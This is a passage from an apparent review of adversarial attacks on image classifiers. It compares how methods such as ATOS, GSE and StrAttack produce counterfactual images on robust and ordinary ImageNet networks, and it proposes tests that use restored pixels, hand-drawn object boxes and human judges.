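Sparse attacks speed up the search because each one leaves fewer features to choose from. Choosing the smallest set of features is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. The solver's check is a bigger obstacle for photographs, because it has to cover every possible value of the free pixels. Ordinary attacks only search for adversarial examples, so they can't guarantee that none exist.

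### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher". For an image, it is an altered picture that the classifier assigns to another class. Finding one can be the same optimisation problem as finding an adversarial example, but a counterfactual has to make sense to a person. On an ordinary network, the nearest image with another label usually differs from the original only by meaningless noise. Researchers therefore tend to use adversarially trained networks, whose gradients look more like parts of objects.

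A counterfactual image reflects the researcher's choice of norm as well as the classifier, since another norm would give another image. Valentyn Boreiko and colleagues limited the change with an ℓ1.5 norm, as a compromise between the few harsh pixel changes that ℓ1 produces and the diffuse change that ℓ2 produces. Duhme and colleagues note that the argument for this compromise was qualitative. Their own measurements support a norm between ℓ1 and ℓ2, but they measured sparsity and smoothness, not whether people understood the images.

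Heshmati and colleagues present ATOS as a method for producing counterfactuals. They attacked two of the most robust ImageNet networks, a Swin-L transformer and a ConvNeXt-L, which keep about 60% and 58% accuracy under AutoAttack. They describe the results as replacing key regions of the original object with features of the new class. For one picture, the untargeted attack changed the prediction to "snail" on both networks but altered the image differently on each, which suggests that the two networks use different features to recognize snails. The changes were visible, as expected for robust networks.

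The choice of attack also mattered. In the same comparison, FWnucl's changes looked like noise. StrAttack always changed the label, but its changes did not always make sense, for example in a picture of a slug. GSE's changes made more sense, though GSE sometimes failed to change the label. These are Heshmati and colleagues' own judgements of two randomly chosen photographs, so they illustrate what the attacks can do but can't establish a ranking.

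On ordinary networks, the same researchers found that the changes lie only partly on the object. In their example, a vision transformer labels a chickadee "vacuum" after the attack. Even with the versions of ATOS that don't group neighbouring pixels, the changes followed the square patches into which the transformer divides the image. The perturbation therefore reveals something about the network's design, but not about birds or vacuum cleaners. Heshmati and colleagues conclude that these attacks reflect how the model perceives the image but aren't meaningful to people.

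This fits poorly with Sadiku and colleagues' statement that GSE perturbs "semantically meaningful" pixels, which they also illustrate with pictures from ordinary networks. The three claims also need separate tests, because ATOS has some of the best interpretability scores on ordinary networks, yet many of its changes miss the object.

### Tests with restored pixels and human judges

To test whether a perturbation lies where the classifier is sensitive, researchers could remove the marked part of the perturbation and measure how much of the original class's lead in the logits returns, then do the same with an unmarked part of equal ℓ2 length. Counting how often the original label returns would not be enough, because a minimal perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, and removing almost any part of it restores the label. Xu and colleagues saw this when they trimmed Carlini and Wagner's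 perturbations.

Shirian and Vadaei's experiment with importance maps comes closer to such a test because it changes how the attack distributes the perturbation across the image. Their attack succeeded more often with the real map than with a shuffled one, which is better evidence of sensitivity than an overlap between two gradient-based quantities.

The claim that perturbations concentrate on the object should be tested against outlines drawn by people instead of maps computed from the classifier. Many ImageNet pictures come with hand-drawn boxes around the object. If the box fills 40% of the picture, a perturbation with 40% of its squared length inside the box is no more concentrated on the object than one spread evenly across the picture.

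Human judges who don't know the target class should decide whether a perturbation shows what an image would need to contain for the classifier to choose that class. In a partial example of such a test, Bartoldson and colleagues had people label attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the labellers often made the same wrong choice as the robust network. The attack could change every pixel, so the perturbations were neither sparse nor grouped. Robust training alone can therefore lead an attack to produce changes that people recognise. To test whether grouping adds anything, judges would have to compare grouped and ungrouped attacks on the same robust network at the same success rate.
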